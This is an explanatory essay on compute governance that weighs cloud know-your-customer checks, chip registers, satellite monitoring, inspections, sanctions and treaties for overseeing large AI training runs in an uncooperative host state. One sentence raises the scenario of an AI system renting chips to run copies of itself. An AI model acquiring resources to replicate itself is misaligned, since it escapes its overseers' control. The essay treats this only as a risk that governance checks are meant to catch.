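*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes several properties that make computing easier to oversee than software. It is *necessary*, since nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it. It is *detectable*, because a large cluster can cover several football fields and needs heavy power and cooling equipment. It is also *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and look up each one's speed.

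Computing is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can keep others from using a published idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. The paper also describes the chip supply chain as unusually concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

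Sastry and colleagues argue that governments need to oversee training as well as regulate how people use models, because a finished model is easy to copy.

An outside government can find a large computing site in a foreign zone and estimate its size, but only the company holding the chips can cut off a user.

### If an American cloud company runs the site

Suppose a zone contains a 40-megawatt data center with 29,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. The host state turns away foreign inspectors. An American cloud company owns the site and rents all of it to one developer.

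#### Checking the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks must. A company would identify any customer using more than a set amount of computing, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. The government could order it to refuse some of them.

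Cloud companies can easily calculate how much computing a customer uses because they bill by the chip-hour. The developer in the zone would use about 70 million chip-hours in 100 days. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the total would be about 10^26 operations. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million, which the cloud company would be very unlikely to overlook.

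The developer could try to hide the run by splitting it between two cloud companies. It might train for 50 days with one, copy the half-trained model and finish with the other, so that each company saw only half the operations. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to work together to prevent this, and they ask the government to explain how competitors can share the information this requires under antitrust law.

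They also want the check to confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent more chips to run copies of itself. Argentina's proposed "nonhuman corporations" would complicate this, because a company run entirely by AI agents could have valid legal papers.

#### Keeping records and cutting off the customer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assigns cloud companies four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and refusing service to those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding.

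The companies have much of the necessary information. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and have basic data on how the hardware behaves. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while chips used to answer users' questions are busiest when those users are awake. Heim and colleagues think companies could probably tell these uses apart and measure the computing used.

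A company can't tell what data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. The US government might therefore learn that somebody was training a very large model in the zone, but not whether they were doing it safely. "Confidential computing" may eventually help. It is a hardware feature that lets someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing what went into it, but the UN board warns that it probably can't withstand spies from every state.

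The host state could forbid the company from sending customer records abroad, while an American warrant under the CLOUD Act could require it to hand them over. The company would then have to break one country's law or leave.

If Washington ordered the company to stop the run, the company could cut off the developer's access from an office in Virginia. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage of cloud services over chip exports, since nobody can recall an exported chip or control its later use. But in a zone, the advantage lasts only while the company controls the building, and the host government could send soldiers to seize the 29,000 chips regardless of the contract.

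Even with the ban on foreign inspectors, the US government could require the company to count its chips and report the total, or to hire an outside auditor. The company's own technicians are in the building every day and could do the counting. The host could refuse the auditor a visa, but to stop the technicians' counts as well, it would have to expel the people who keep the machines running.

#### From safety checks to export checks

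The US government has proposed customer checks for a narrower purpose. President Biden's 2023 order would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers training frontier models and be able to shut down those customers' training runs. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not include those duties.

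The November 2026 export rule brought back customer checks, requiring data centers and chip exporters to investigate whether a customer has direct or indirect owners in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is hard to tell who owns a company from its name alone. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that senators asked Nvidia about, reportedly made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

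The resemblance to banking may reflect who wrote the rule. The Treasury Department, which enforces American financial sanctions, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule mainly covers who owns the customer, so a Californian developer could rent all 29,000 chips in the zone without describing the run to BIS. Egan and Heim had hoped one scheme would serve both export controls and safety.

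The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, objected to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would add little for safety, because a company could still choose not to report a customer worth $140 million.

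### If a local company owns the chips

Now suppose that a company from the host state owns the same 29,000 chips and does no business in the United States.

American export law still covers the chips, so the company would need a licence before renting them to a Chinese developer. But BIS would have to rely on the company's own account of its customers, and could do little more than threaten to stop future sales. The company's usage records might be false, or it might keep none. If it trained its own model, there would be no customer to check. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house training too, so that a company can't avoid them by calling itself an internal user, but only the host state could enforce this in an uncooperative zone.

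If the developer is foreign, its home state can still question its executives and examine its bank payments. If the developer is local too, outsiders have to find out about the run in other ways.

#### Registers of chips and clusters

A register would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and again whenever it changed hands. Few companies make and sell these chips, so starting a register would require help only from them and their governments. Keeping it accurate would be harder because every later owner would also have to report.

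In this case, the register would show that a supplier had sold 29,000 H100s to the local company. If the company then sold 10,000 of them to a neighbor and told nobody, the register would be wrong until someone counted the chips. It would also miss smuggled chips and any that Huawei made, unless China took part.

Biden's order included a simpler register, which listed clusters rather than chips. Companies had to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do. A cluster that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. A 29,000-chip site could do the same in about three months, but it would have been too small to report even if the order had applied in the zone. A register covering every run above 10^26 operations would have to include much smaller clusters, and therefore many more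 owners.

The November rule may provide a partial replacement. Its reporting condition for American companies should give BIS a list of their new chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and the three other countries the rule singled out, but not of those in places such as Honduras.

#### Satellites and power use

Governments can photograph a site by satellite without anyone's permission. From the images, analysts can measure the cooling equipment and electrical substation to estimate how much power the site could draw and roughly how many chips that would support.

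Estimates from the images would be too imprecise to show whether a site of this size would cross the threshold in 100 days. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, a 40-megawatt site might be estimated at anywhere from 29 to 56 megawatts. If all the chips were H100s, that range would correspond to 20,000 to 40,000 chips and 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The operator could cross the threshold anyway by running the chips for longer. The images would be more useful for a gigawatt campus, which is far above the threshold even if the estimate is badly wrong.

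A register of chips would make the images more informative. If the site had cooling for 80 megawatts but the register listed only 29,000 chips, which would need less, the owner might have smuggled in more chips or left room to expand. Other governments could then ask about that discrepancy.

An owner could also hide the site. Sastry and colleagues point out that some data centers are underground and that others could be inside industrial plants, though in 2024 they knew of no underground AI supercomputer. A zone with a metal smelter would be a good place to hide one, since smelters also use enormous amounts of power and give off a lot of heat.

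#### Inspection

Inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and read the logs that show which jobs have run. They would need the host state's consent to enter the building. Without it, a foreign government can only punish the refusal, and the punishment may come too late. Under BIS's policy, the local company would be added to the export blacklist 120 days after the host first blocked a check. A 100-day job that began on the day of the refusal would have finished by then.

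A host that disliked foreign visitors might accept instruments instead, though the operator would have to let someone install them. The UN board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors that measure how much data passes between chips. The monitors would detect the constant heavy traffic of a training run, but neither instrument could show what the model was learning.

More ambitious designs would build the checks into the chips, so that the hardware could prove what computation it had done. Experts disagree widely about how hard this would be. The most optimistic estimate the board found was two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it can't be done.

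Employees may be a better source of information. A small zone would have to bring in many of its specialists, and some would eventually go home. The UN board lists whistleblower protection among the main ways to verify what AI developers do. Other governments could offer this protection, perhaps with a visa, without the host state's agreement.

| Tool | Who has to cooperate | American cloud company runs the site | Local company owns the chips |
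|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The operator | Work, unless the developer splits the run | Depend on the operator's word |
| Usage records | The operator | Available until the host blocks them | Missing or possibly false |
| Chip register | Makers, sellers and later owners | Accurate while the company reports | Accurate only for the first sale |
| Satellite images | Nobody in the zone | A check on the company's reports | Show the site and its rough size |
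| Inspection | The host state | The company's staff can do part of the job | Impossible without consent |
| Whistleblowers | An employee | Possible | Possible |

### Putting pressure on the host state

Since so much depends on the host state's consent, other governments may try to win it. The United States has already threatened to restrict chips and trade for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. That threat concerns Chinese access, but the United States could also make chip sales depend on safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that only buyers who agreed to minimum standards should get the best American chips.

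*Conditions on investment* would help if the site needed foreign money. Since 2023 the United States has restricted American investment in parts of China's technology industry, and it could also restrict investment in data centers in zones that refuse inspection. This would have little effect if the host government or a Gulf fund had paid for the site.

A host that gives in might also owe the operator compensation if it had promised not to change the rules for decades, as Argentina may do in its tax bill.

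A *grey list* for AI would warn banks, insurers and chip suppliers about countries that don't supervise their data centers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already had agreed standards and a way of assessing countries when it began grey-listing them, and AI has no comparable body. The list would also work slowly. Uzbekistan took two years to fix the faults FATF had named, long enough for seven 100-day training runs. A grey list could discourage a country from becoming a haven, but it would do little about a run already in progress.

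*Sanctions* are faster. The US Treasury could freeze the operator's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, which would deter many foreign banks too. In the Golden Triangle, though, the sanctioned operator's zone kept growing for six years, until China, Thailand and Laos itself acted. An AI zone with Chinese chips and a friendly neighbor might withstand sanctions for as long.

### Treaties and the countries outside them

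An international agreement could combine several of these tools. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls promising, a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a very capable model. The computing provider would confirm the notice before giving the developer access. Governments could later add a licence and let only certified developers from participating countries use large clusters.

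If the United States joined, its cloud company in the zone would have to turn away an uncertified developer, whatever the host state thought, but the local company would not have to. The board acknowledges that developers could respond to some forms of verification by renting computing in another jurisdiction.

A treaty normally covers all of a member state's territory, so a member couldn't quietly leave its zone out. Oversight is harder when the host state never joins, because a treaty binds only the states that join it.

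An AI treaty could bar its members from selling chips, spare parts and cloud services to countries that stay out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly barred its members from trading in those chemicals with non-members. It also set up a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The AI data center moratorium bill in Congress would have the United States act alone, by banning chip exports to countries without safeguards.

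Such a ban would need both the United States and China to take part. If only American suppliers did, a zone outside the treaty could buy chips from Huawei, if Beijing was willing to export them. If both countries took part, the zone would have to rely on smuggling and on the hardware it already had.

Treaty membership doesn't guarantee inspection either. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, expelled international inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A country could likewise join an AI treaty, import chips and then leave. Restricting its access to chips then would slow construction of its next cluster, but it could keep using the one it had already built.

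Bolder proposals would limit training itself. The UN board cites a 2023 paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that calls for a worldwide cap on the computing used for advanced AI. Developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a country outside the treaty under a cap than under a duty to give notice.

### Objections

#### Privacy and surveillance

Cloud customers include newspapers, hospitals and political parties, and many would not want their cloud company to report on them to a government. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns only a few corporations whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. Cloud companies already collect most of the data for billing.

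That reply is persuasive for a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no hospital will reach by accident, but less so if governments lower the threshold. The November export rule already applies to the equivalent of about 760 H100s, a fortieth of the computing capacity at the site in the zone. The rule's purpose was national security rather than safety, but it shows how far officials may go once the checks exist. As algorithms improve, a given level of capability will also require less computing, giving governments another reason to lower the threshold.

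The checks could also drive customers away. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight might make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. Those customers might move to local operators, and the checks would then cover a smaller share of the world's computing. Heim and colleagues propose that many countries adopt the same rules. This would remove the reason to switch, but it requires cooperation, which an uncooperative zone does not give.

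#### Secrets and targets

Some governments will object that verification exposes military secrets, since a cluster's location and size may reveal what a country is planning. After the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf, they can also argue that a register of large data centers would be a list of targets. Omitting exact addresses would offer limited protection, because satellites can find most of the big sites. Owners of small, hidden or military sites have more to lose from listing them, and so have more reason to leave them off.

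The UN board suggests that rival states build and guard data centers together for their most sensitive work. This might suit the United States and China, but a zone that doesn't want foreign inspectors is unlikely to accept foreign guards.

#### Power in a few hands

The concentration that makes computing governable also gives a few countries power over all the others. The US government issued the November rule without the usual advance notice and comment, and changed the terms for five countries on the day it took effect. A Malaysian university may now need a US licence to get advanced chips, while an American cloud company nearby needs only a report from its supplier.

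Supporters of compute governance argue that trusted verification could make the technology easier to share, because a supplier that can check what a distant cluster is doing has less reason to refuse the sale. Egan and Heim prefer monitored cloud access to a complete ban. They expect a ban would drive customers away from American companies and encourage China to build its own alternatives.

For a poorer country, renting computing power is cheaper than building a cluster and gives its researchers access to better chips. However, a foreign company could switch off that access at any time. Regulators see this as an advantage, but the country might reasonably prefer to own its chips, even if they are slower.

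The Montreal Protocol's fund could be a model for a better bargain. Countries that accepted inspection could receive a guaranteed supply of computing, with an international body rather than the United States deciding disputes. This would also make becoming a haven less appealing, because a host state that refused inspection would lose the guaranteed supply. Rich countries would have to pay for the arrangement, and the United States would have to give up some control over who gets the chips.
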